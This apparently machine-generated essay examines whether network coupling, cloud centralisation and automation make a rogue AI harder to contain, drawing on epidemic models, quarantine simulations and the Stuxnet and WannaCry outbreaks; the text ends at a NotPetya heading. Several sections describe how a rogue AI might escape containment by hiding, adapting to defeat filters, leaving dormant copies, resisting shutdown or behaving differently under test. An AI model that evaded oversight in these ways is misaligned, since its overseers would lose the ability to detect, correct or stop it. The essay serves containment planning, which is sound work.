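# Does growing digital interconnection make a rogue AI system harder to contain?

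## What containment requires and which kinds of interconnection matter

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps acting outside the control of those responsible for it. Containing it means detecting it, locating the machines it runs on, isolating them, removing the system and keeping it from coming back. Planning for containment is a young field. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the most relevant work dates from the past year, and that the literature deals almost entirely with preventing loss of control rather than with what to do afterwards.

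The networks in which containment would take place are also changing. More people and machines are online each year, a few companies rent out much of the world's computing, and software increasingly installs updates, grants access and runs equipment without a person approving each step. Some of these changes would probably help a rogue AI, but the same connections also carry alarms, repairs and shutdown commands.

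### Rogue AI, misuse and malfunction

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research institute, define loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition does not depend on motive, so it can cover a system that has misread its task as well as one that resists shutdown, provided that people cannot constrain it.

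Other definitions set different thresholds. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so an agent that an engineer switches off the same afternoon would not count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) has a looser test, which a model meets when it departs from its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or restrain the results. RAND's wording suits a study of containment better than the Safety Report's, because interconnection might make control harder or easier to regain, and a definition should not settle that in advance.

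Misuse is a different problem because someone is in control. When a criminal uses an AI system to break into a company, the system may be working exactly as that person intends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats harmful human use as a separate pathway from autonomous misalignment, with its own causes and safeguards. Police can arrest a criminal, but there may be nobody behind a rogue AI to arrest or bargain with.

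Much of the evidence on containment comes from misuse, because people have long experience with it. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that act together under remote control, often from a central computer called a command server. Both show how hard it can be to clear unwanted software from a large network, but they are imperfect stand-ins for a capable AI system because they cannot reason about the people trying to remove them.

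A rogue AI system also differs from an ordinary technical failure, though the two can be hard to separate. A faulty update can stop thousands of computers, but it does nothing to keep itself going, and the disruption ends once engineers repair the fault. Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into an adversarial form, in which a system works against human control, and an accidental form, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. Breaking the coupling between the systems involved ends an accidental case but may not end an adversarial one, since the system can adapt to what the responders do. In the first hours, responders may not know what kind of incident they are facing, because a person with a stolen password and an agent with the same password can leave identical records.

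### The five tasks of containment

Gruetzemacher bases the steps of a response on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard cycle for computer security incidents, which runs from preparation through detection, containment, eradication and recovery to a review afterwards. In that cycle, "containment" means only halting an incident in progress. The broader sense covers the whole cycle, since a rogue AI that responders have halted but not removed is still a danger.

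Detecting a rogue AI system requires records of network activity and someone who reads them and knows what normal activity looks like. Somani and colleagues find that current methods rely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They add that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers can also only monitor a model that runs where they can see it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the file of learned numbers it needs to run, and then run and alter the model privately. The developer cannot recall those copies.

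To locate a system, responders must trace a network address to a physical machine, then find somebody with authority over that machine. The information needed for the second step is often missing. Censys, a company that scans the public internet, reports in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) that about 70% of the industrial control equipment strangers can reach online is on consumer and mobile networks. Registration data for these networks often names the telephone company rather than the utility or factory that runs the device, so a researcher can find the equipment and still have no way to warn its owner. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) caution in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* that the locations on their own map of such devices can also be misleading. A large AI model would be easier to search for than a water pump in one respect, because the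 powerful processors it needs are found in far fewer places.

Isolation requires a chokepoint, which is a place, company or service that much activity passes through and where someone can cut it off. It also requires people willing to accept the other losses the cut causes, which may range from one customer's account to a national network. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI system operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these alone could sustain it locally, so one cut might end its global reach without stopping it everywhere. Somani and colleagues regard firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

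In theory, the most complete form of isolation is an air gap, which physically separates a computer from outside networks. Many industrial sites rely on weaker isolation. Rodda and Mavroudis describe a "walled garden" approach, in which operators guard the network's perimeter because securing the old equipment inside would cost too much. If the perimeter fails, the devices inside have almost nothing else to protect them.

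Removal requires access to every machine that holds a copy and a reliable way to tell clean machines from affected ones. In an accidental case, disabling whatever lets the systems coordinate may be enough. Gruetzemacher expects adversarial cases to be much harder, because inactive copies could remain on scattered devices after the visible activity has stopped. Removal also conflicts with isolation, since engineers can clean thousands of machines quickly only if they can reach them remotely, and isolation may have cut the links they would use.

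To keep the system from returning, responders have to fix the weakness that let the incident begin, withdraw the access the system had acquired, and keep monitoring the network. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before dealing with the system itself recreates the conditions that preceded containment. Open-weight models complicate this task most because somebody can always start another copy. A new copy need not go rogue, but the risk remains if the circumstances that produced the first incident are still in place.

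### Three kinds of interconnection

"Interconnection" covers at least three developments that affect these tasks differently. Network coupling is how directly a change or fault in one connected system affects others. Cloud centralisation is the concentration of computing and storage in a few large providers. Automated infrastructure consists of systems that install updates, grant access, add computing capacity or run equipment without a person approving each step. These developments often grow together, but they don't have to. For example, a factory with its own servers can be tightly coupled and heavily automated without using a cloud provider.

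Coupling hinders containment by letting a local problem become widespread, even when the sites are not directly linked. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study by the security company Bitsight, points to one piece of controller software that more than 500 hardware vendors use, and to installers who repeat the same configuration, mistakes included, at every site they set up. A weakness in one place is therefore present in hundreds of others. Coupling can also help, because in principle one correction from a supplier can protect every customer, but in industry this often fails to happen. Umbelino notes that equipment stays in service for 20 to 30 years and that few operators adopt the secure versions of its communication standards, while Rodda and Mavroudis found devices whose known flaws had gone uncorrected for years.

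Cloud centralisation can make a rogue AI harder to contain because other services run on the same infrastructure. If the AI gained control of a provider's own management systems, the surest way to stop it might be to shut down services on which hospitals and banks also depend, and officials could reasonably hesitate to do that. In a less extreme case, centralisation helps responders because the provider knows which account rents which machine, keeps records of the machine's activity and can switch it off remotely, without having to trace the owners of ten thousand separate computers.

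Automation mostly changes the speed of events. A system that automatically grants access or adds computing capacity could give a rogue AI resources before anyone reviewed the request. But automatic defences can also act before a person could. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers that would halt AI systems when they cross a preset limit, modelled on trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors. The proposal is mainly for accidental loss of control. Against an adversary that adapts, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation under human authority, which is slower. Automatic defences therefore probably help most when the AI system is not trying to get around them.

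### How fast interconnection is growing

The most familiar statistic is the number of people online. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up from 6.1 billion in 2025 (ITU 2026). It first put the 2025 figure at 6 billion, so the correction was about half the size of a year's growth. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. A headcount gives equal weight to a villager who occasionally connects by phone and a city dweller whose bank, heating and employer all depend on networked software, although only the second case is very informative about coupling.

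Data traffic is not a much better measure of the interconnection that matters for containment. *Ericsson Mobility Report* (Baburajan, 2026) reports, from the equipment maker's figures, that mobile networks carried 22% more data in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Video accounts for roughly 77% of that traffic, and watching more of it does not make a power station easier to disrupt.

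Counts of devices come closer, though they depend heavily on what counts as a device. The market research firm IoT Analytics put the number of connected objects, from sensors to vehicles, at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, up 13% in a year, with businesses accounting for 45% of the connections. Another firm, Berg Insight, counted only objects on mobile phone networks and arrived at 4.2 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). Three Chinese operators serve about 2.9 billion of those, or some 70%. A few operators can therefore connect billions of scattered objects, which matters for isolation but isn't apparent from the total. Neither total measures computing power. An electricity meter cannot run a large AI model, although it might still end up in a botnet.

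Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses offering AI services in early 2026, up about 60% from 183,000 in October 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The count does not distinguish servers that can run an advanced model from small chat pages that pass questions to someone else's server.

Cloud concentration, measured by market share, has hardly changed. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group data showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 26%, 19% and 16% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 61% together. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63%, up from 61% two years earlier, so the latest figure returns it to its 2023 level. The market itself grew 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter, and newcomers such as SpaceX and Anthropic have entered the top ten.

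However, cloud spending is a poor guide to where AI systems run. It leaves out the machines a provider uses for its own models and those that companies keep on their own premises. In TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, Roy Illsley of the research firm Omdia estimates that the cloud handled 36% of all computing workloads in 2025, the same share as companies' own premises. If workloads followed spending, which they may not, the three largest providers would handle somewhat over a fifth of the total. That is a large share for three companies to have within reach, but most computing would still run elsewhere.

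Industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and switch machinery, matter because a fault in them has physical effects. Published counts of how many can be reached from the internet vary widely, and none supports a claim of explosive growth. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 devices. Censys counted about 134,000 in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. Umbelino reports around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025, with no sustained growth. The studies covered different types of equipment and counted different things, and addresses change so often that one device can appear more than once. Some of the devices counted are decoys set up by security researchers to attract attackers, and Rodda and Mavroudis warn that scanning services do not recognise all of them. An older comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center found a similar spread, with two services detecting over 100,000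 systems and a third detecting 61,000.

The counts also miss controllers that an intruder could reach indirectly through an office network, and they can't be expressed as a share of all controllers because nobody knows the total. Yet even a modest number of exposed controllers can lead to harm. On 30 July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of attacks on exposed controllers at water and wastewater systems, and a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency the same day reported incidents in at least seven states. According to Censys, the attacks locked operators out of their equipment, led to notices telling residents to boil their water, and left staff running the plants by hand for long periods. Internet scans cannot measure how many other sites have kept a manual fallback.

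## What network theory predicts about spread and removal

In epidemic models, the pattern of links between devices can matter more than the number of devices. Computer scientists have used models of infectious disease since at least 1991, and physicists began using them around 2000, when they had the first large maps of the internet. The models describe malware or failing equipment, so they apply to rogue AI only to the extent that their assumptions hold for a system that can reason.

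### The epidemic threshold

The simplest model treats every machine as either healthy or infected. An infected machine infects each healthy machine linked to it at rate β. Engineers clean each infected machine at rate γ, after which it can be infected again. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues call this the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). They contrast it with the SIR model, where recovery brings permanent immunity and every outbreak eventually ends. SIS is the better model of containment when engineers can clean a machine but have not yet fixed the weakness that let the infection in.

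The ratio β/γ decides whether the infection lasts. If an infected machine takes ten days on average to infect a given neighbour, and engineers take one day to clean it, the ratio is 0.1. The epidemic threshold is the ratio above which an infection can persist. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks* (2001), derive it as

β/γ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where k is a machine's number of links, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k over all machines and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. This is a mean-field result, which means that it treats all machines with the same number of links as alike and ignores exactly which machine connects to which.

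If every machine has 4 links, ⟨k⟩ is 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 16 and the threshold is 0.25, so an infection with a ratio of 0.1 dies out. If 90% of the machines instead have 2 links and the other 10%, the hubs, have 22, the network has the same number of links and ⟨k⟩ is still 4. But ⟨k²⟩ rises to 52 and the threshold falls to about 0.077, so the same infection persists. This happens because infections travel along links, and 55% of all link ends are on hubs. A random link leads to a machine with 13 links on average, which is why the threshold is 1/13.

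Some real networks are far more uneven than this. In a scale-free network, most nodes have very few links and a few have very many. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), found that the threshold falls to zero in an infinitely large scale-free network, so any infection can persist, however slowly it spreads. In real networks, which are finite, the threshold is small but not zero. For a standard scale-free model with an average of 6 links per machine, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.048 with a million machines and 0.032 with a billion. Making the network a thousand times larger lowers the threshold by only a third, whereas doubling the links per machine halves it. In this model, the number of devices online is weak evidence about containment, weaker than changes in how densely and unevenly they connect.

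More reassuringly, the same paper found that slow infections persist only at low levels. In the 6-link network, a ratio of 0.065 leaves roughly 1.2% of machines infected at any time. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this explained an old puzzle about computer viruses. The 814 viruses they analysed, which circulated between 1996 and 2000, had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although remedies usually came out within days or weeks and few computers ever caught any one virus. The result is less reassuring about a rogue AI, because containment includes removal, and 1.2% of a million machines is 12,000 copies.

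### Defending the hubs

In the worked example, engineers could secure the 10% of machines that have 22 links so that they neither catch the infection nor pass it on. More than half of the other machines' links would then lead to secured machines, and the threshold would rise from 0.077 to about 0.69, well above the evenly linked network's 0.25. The formula understates the benefit, because with random wiring most of the unsecured machines would be in chains of only a few machines, where no infection could spread far.

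Securing a random 10% of machines would raise the threshold only to about 0.085. Stopping an infection with a ratio of 0.2 would require securing about 62% of machines at random. Whether hubs help an infection or its containment therefore depends on whether their owners defend them.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also simulated infections on a map of the real internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the level of infection by less than half, but immunising the best-connected nodes, a very small share of the total, stopped the infection from persisting. They concluded that some global organisation would have to secure a selected set of routers or domains, and admitted that it was hard to see how such an organisation would operate.

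Removing hubs is difficult partly because they are hard to identify. *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks* describes finding them as "extremely unrealistic" in large networks without central organisation, and *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review, considers the strategy impractical in many real situations because it needs information about the whole network. Cloud providers are better placed because they have records of their own machines. But a link in these models is any route by which the infection can pass, so a small software supplier with few physical connections is still a hub if thousands of customers install its updates automatically. It would not stand out on a map of cables and routers.

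### What happens when responders remove machines

Isolating machines removes them from the network, which affects everyone else who uses it. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from two model networks of 10,000 nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. One network had links spread fairly evenly, and the other was scale-free, with a few nodes having far more links than most. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of nodes made no difference to the average distance, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the scale-free network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, compared with 28% for the even one. A map of the internet, made up of around 6,200 separately run networks, was more fragile. Removing a random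 2.5% of them had no effect on the average distance, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing about 3% in the same way broke the map into fragments.

Responders who shut down infected machines wherever they happen to find them are removing nodes almost at random, and any copies they miss stay as well connected as before. Disconnecting the hubs would isolate those copies, but it would also cut off ordinary users and block remote repairs.

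The damage may also extend beyond the network that responders cut. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers for control and computers that need the stations for electricity. When a node fails, its partner in the other network fails too. That may disconnect more nodes, whose partners then fail, until the failures stop spreading or every node has failed.

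A single randomly wired network keeps one large connected part as long as its nodes average more than 1 link. Two such networks that depend on each other need an average of about 2.45. If both networks average 4 links, each alone could lose 75% of its nodes before the large connected part disappeared, but the pair can lose only about 39%. The pair also fails abruptly, with the share of nodes still working together falling from about 31% to almost zero as losses cross that limit. Hubs also lose their protective value, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

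These figures describe a bad case, since every node in the model depends on exactly one partner and has no backup. Batteries, spare suppliers or staff who can run a plant by hand would all interrupt the cascade. The model also leaves out infection, but it shows that when networks are coupled, officials who disconnect part of one to stop a rogue AI cannot assume that the losses will stay in that part.

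### How fast and how complete a quarantine must be

The threshold determines whether an infection can persist in the long run, but with a fast worm the first few hours matter more. Moore, Shannon and colleagues argue in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than older viruses, while people clean machines at about the same pace as before, and that this undermines most of the earlier work on thresholds. They therefore left recovery out of their model and simulated how well a network could block a worm during its first 24 hours.

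The study compared two defences, using a worm like Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001, as the baseline. One defence blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and the other filters out traffic containing the worm's recognisable content. Even if every machine on the internet took part, blocking had to react within 20 minutes to keep the worm to 1% of its potential victims. Filtering had 2 hours to react, because detecting one copy was enough to protect against all of them. For a worm ten times as aggressive, keeping infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes by blocking or 18 minutes by filtering. For one a hundred times as aggressive, filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

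Universal participation is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also tested partial participation on a map of the internet from the time of Code Red. With a 2-hour reaction time, filtering by customers in 75% of the internet's separately run networks still let the baseline worm reach over a quarter of its potential victims. Filtering by the 40 largest internet service providers kept it below 5%. The large providers did better because they carry other people's traffic, and the top 10 alone covered about 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. This is good evidence that concentration can help responders, since 40 companies are much easier to coordinate than thousands.

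Even so, a few gaps could make a quarantine fail. The 100 largest providers covered all but 0.3% of the paths between the affected networks. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still infected at least 18% of its potential victims through the remaining gaps, no matter how quickly the providers reacted. Moore and colleagues concluded that a successful quarantine would need to act automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths. Their map is 25 years old, so the number of companies required today could be quite different.

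Defenders who cannot react that fast could divide the network in advance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the effect on a large fleet of AI agents that can compromise one another. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, outbreaks stay tiny. If the average is two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into ten isolated segments would cap an outbreak from a single source at about 8% of the fleet. Unlike quarantine, this protection does not depend on anyone noticing the outbreak in time, but the calculation assumes perfect isolation between segments. The worm simulations suggest that small leaks could matter a great deal.

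### Tight coupling and normal accidents

In all these models, someone outside the network can see what is happening, but in a real incident the people in charge may not understand what their own systems are doing. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this problem the centre of *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies such as nuclear power and chemical plants. He singled out complex interactions, where components affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling, where one event follows another quickly and there is little slack for anyone to intervene.

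When a system has both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident that nobody could have foreseen. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, even if they are rare. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Extra safety equipment does not necessarily help, because it adds complexity. On this view, an automatic cut-off for AI systems could be one more component that interacts with the rest in unexpected ways.

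Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts of a system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central command and rehearsed procedures. Containing a rogue AI would probably raise the same conflict. Local engineers know which machines their hospital or factory cannot do without, but somebody has to coordinate the quarantine because it may fail if it leaves gaps.

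The main reply came from Berkeley researchers who studied organisations with very good safety records. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled operations, yet were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted. If that is right, coupling makes control harder but doesn't make failure inevitable, and good organisation can offset much of the added difficulty.

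Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) summarise a later commentary in which Perrow repeats that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running. This makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence, because a long record without accidents may only mean that one has not happened yet. Bourrier (2011) thinks that both sides' ideas apply to fewer cases than people assume, and notes that Perrow defined normal accidents very narrowly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

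The high-reliability cases only partly resemble a rogue AI incident. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews repeat the same dangerous work every day and learn from small mistakes, whereas few responders would have faced a rogue AI before. The Berkeley findings are more encouraging for the parts of the response that are routine for cloud and telephone companies, such as cutting off a customer or restoring a server.

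*Normal Accidents* has already influenced writing on AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's (2018) argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing aims and race one another. Suggested remedies include limiting how far AI is integrated into important social functions and restricting its autonomy or speed. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that applying Perrow to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions that matter in it. A general statement that networks have become more tightly coupled is not enough.

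### How well the models fit a rogue AI

The epidemic models assume that an infection spreads in a fixed way, can live on any vulnerable machine and does not try to hide. These assumptions may not hold for a capable AI system. Some would lead the models to overestimate its spread, and others to underestimate it.

The network models are too pessimistic because they ignore computing needs. A worm can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, but a large AI model needs powerful hardware, so machines that cannot run it are in effect immune. If only one machine in a hundred could host the system, and those machines were scattered at random, the threshold of 0.077 in the worked example would rise to 7.7. In practice, suitable machines are grouped in data centres with fast connections between them, so the threshold would rise by less.

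This restraint disappears if a behaviour spreads instead of a copy of the model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies an epidemic model to running AI agents that exchange messages or files. In the model, an outbreak grows if each affected agent, before it is corrected, reaches enough others that more than one adopts its behaviour on average. In 20 test scenarios, agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited another agent's harmful work in progress. The researchers supplied that work artificially and did not measure whether the agents would pass it on, so the tests show that agents are susceptible, but not that an outbreak would sustain itself.

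Ignoring adaptation probably makes the models too optimistic. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a transmission rate fitted in one setting may no longer hold after the agents adapt. In a rough biological parallel, *Evolution of mutating pathogens in networked populations* (2025) proves, for a simplified network, that a pathogen starting far below the threshold still has some chance of evolving past it. That chance may be tiny, and *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* (2021) finds that weaker pathogens have further to evolve. An AI system, however, could look for improvements on purpose instead of relying on random mutation. Adaptation would also weaken content filtering, the most effective defence in the worm simulations. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy had different content,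 filtering would do no better than blocking known machines, which would leave defenders 20 minutes to respond to the baseline worm instead of 2 hours. Defenders adapt too, and may use AI to do it, so how far the models are off depends on which side learns faster.

Deliberate hiding also makes infections harder to eliminate than the models predict, because nobody cleans a machine that seems healthy. In the evenly linked network, an infection with a ratio of 0.2 dies out, but if hiding doubles the time before removal, the ratio becomes 0.4 and the infection persists. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts likewise depend on recognising symptoms, as Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) point out in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests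 that the 2003 SARS outbreak was far easier to control than COVID-19 because SARS symptoms tended to appear before patients became infectious.

Isolating the visible cases cannot contain an outbreak if hidden cases cause enough of the spread. If each infected machine would infect three others, and half of those infections came from machines that nobody had noticed, then perfectly isolating the rest would still leave an average of 1.5 new infections per machine, so the outbreak would keep growing. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* reaches the same conclusion for diseases in which both transmissibility and the share of hidden transmission are high. However, a system that avoids attention may have to copy itself less often and use less computing power, which lowers β as well as γ.

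A rogue AI might not need to spread. A single copy with enough computing power could keep working through ordinary network connections for as long as nobody found it. In an epidemic model, an infection that never leaves its first machine is a success for the defenders, so a threshold based on copying would not measure this danger.

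## Worm outbreaks and what stopped them

Past worm outbreaks offer a partial check on these models. Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya are among the best documented, and they ended in very different ways. Two older worms, the Morris worm of 1988 and Slammer of 2003, suggest what was possible when the internet was much smaller.

The Morris worm appeared in November 1988. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. GAO put the whole internet at a little over 60,000 computers, so the worm may have reached almost a tenth of it. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It wasted staff and computer time but did no permanent damage. GAO thought a few changes to the program could have made it very destructive.

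Slammer was much faster. In January 2003 it doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At its initial rate it would have reached those machines, at least 75,000 servers, in less than three minutes. But its copies produced so much traffic that they obstructed one another, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) reported that the same traffic slowed the internet for everyone else. Bradner (2003) thought Slammer vindicated researchers who had argued a year earlier that a worm might take over the internet in as little as 15 minutes, too fast for defenders to do much. Even so, Slammer infected only about a fifth as many machines as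 Code Red, which had taken most of 12 hours to spread in 2001.

### Stuxnet

*The internet worm*, an analysis of the Morris worm in NASA's archive, cautions that an attack on an open network reveals little about the closed networks used for critical operations. Stuxnet did reach a closed network. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) concludes that its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and that its makers wanted to wear out the plant's centrifuges while making the damage look like ordinary equipment trouble.

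An air gap did not keep Stuxnet out of the plant, because contractors regularly crossed it. They were allowed to connect their equipment to the plant's control systems, and some of their laptops and portable drives were infected. The air gap did prevent Stuxnet's makers from directing the attack remotely. According to a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, they therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself.

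Stuxnet then spread far beyond Natanz. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The true number was probably higher, because the count included only machines that could contact the makers' command servers. Using samples it recovered, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran.

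Stuxnet never searched for random targets and spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on portable drives. For this reason, Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error released it onto the open internet. Contractors at Natanz had other clients, those clients had other contractors, and some of these companies had remote connections to one another's networks, so Stuxnet spread around the world through a chain of trusted links. These links, some of which were people with laptops, would not have shown up in a count of devices on the internet.

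Stuxnet took a long time to detect. Symantec confirmed that it had existed for at least a year before a small Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. Langner writes that the company "practically stumbled over" it. Somebody had submitted an earlier version to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but the antivirus industry took six years to recognise what it was.

Several things then slowed the outbreak. Microsoft corrected two of the flaws Stuxnet used, in August and September 2010. Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the command servers in August, so the makers could no longer monitor or update the program in Iran. According to Langner, they could not have called off the attack anyway, because they had built in no way to deactivate the code on controllers it had already infected. Engineers at the plant could have deactivated it by reloading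 the controllers from clean computers, if they had known they needed to.

The block also made the outbreak harder for outsiders to observe. Symantec had been monitoring traffic to the command servers since July to count infections and help warn victims. On 22 August it noticed that Iran was no longer reporting new infections, which it attributed to the block rather than a real decline. Anyone who saw the falling numbers without knowing about the block might have concluded that the outbreak was ending.

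Stuxnet's makers also programmed the versions that spread in 2009 and 2010 to stop infecting new machines on 24 June 2012. Unlike a remote command, an expiry date works on a machine with no network connection. But it only helps if the makers choose to include it, and this one came two years after the outbreak became public. It also did not remove the program from machines that were already infected.

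### WannaCry and the accidental switch

WannaCry spread over the open internet within hours. On 12 May 2017 it began locking files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effects on England's National Health Service (NHS), gives a worldwide total of more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

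That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, obtained a copy of the worm. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain, so he registered it. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), his own account, explains that this was routine. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because infected machines that contact a researcher's server reveal where they are. He did not know that he had also stopped the worm. That evening a colleague told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files. He had to run the worm twice on a test machine to establish that the registration had prevented the encryption.

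Each copy of WannaCry first tried to reach the domain. If it got an answer, it shut down; otherwise, it locked the computer and looked for others to infect. Some people thought the makers had included this check as an emergency stop. Hutchins thinks it was a badly designed attempt to avoid study. Some of the test environments that researchers use answer for any domain, even one that does not exist, so an answer would have been a sign that the program was running in a laboratory. Once Hutchins owned the domain, every copy that could reach it got an answer and shut down.

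The National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated on the evening of 12 May, but Hutchins says he registered the domain in mid-afternoon, about six hours into the outbreak, and only understood the effect later. Of the 34 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and similar services) where WannaCry locked devices, 29 were in two regions of England. NHS England believes those regions suffered most because the worm reached them earlier in the day.

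The switch could not help computers that WannaCry had already locked. It also failed wherever a copy could not reach the domain. Hutchins confirmed this by blocking the connection on his test machine, after which the program locked the files. An organisation that cut its internet connection therefore kept new copies out but removed the switch's protection from any machine inside that was already infected.

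The switch was fragile in other ways. Hutchins's servers came close to their maximum load that afternoon, partly because a large botnet he had diverted to them the week before was using up their bandwidth. If they had failed, new infections would have started locking files again. Attackers later used another botnet to try to knock the domain offline. By 15 May somebody had released an altered version, which luckily still had a switch but checked a different domain. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that its team registered that domain too and saw about one connection a second.

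Microsoft had issued a patch, an update that corrects a flaw, two months before the outbreak. It would have protected most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected, because they ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. But it could not force them to, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

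When the WannaCry outbreak began, about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Microsoft released a patch immediately afterwards. Some medical devices, including MRI scanners, had Windows XP built in, and hospitals had to rely on the manufacturers to update them. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out even without the patch by managing their firewalls properly.

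Disconnection can also cause harm, as it did in the NHS. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts, but 46 of these did not report an infection. Some had shut down their email or left the network that connects NHS sites, because no central advice had reached them in time. Others could not see patient records because an infected trust had shut down systems they shared. With email off, trusts could not receive instructions from national bodies, and staff resorted to WhatsApp on their own phones. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients elsewhere. The precautions caused some of this disruption, but nobody knows how much.

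The infection persisted after the switch. Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS identified another 92 organisations with machines trying to contact the domain. Some may have been doing so as part of their own security work, but others had probably caught the worm after the switch had made it harmless. Those infected organisations depended on Hutchins's domain staying online to keep the worm harmless.

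### NotPetya and the server in Lagos

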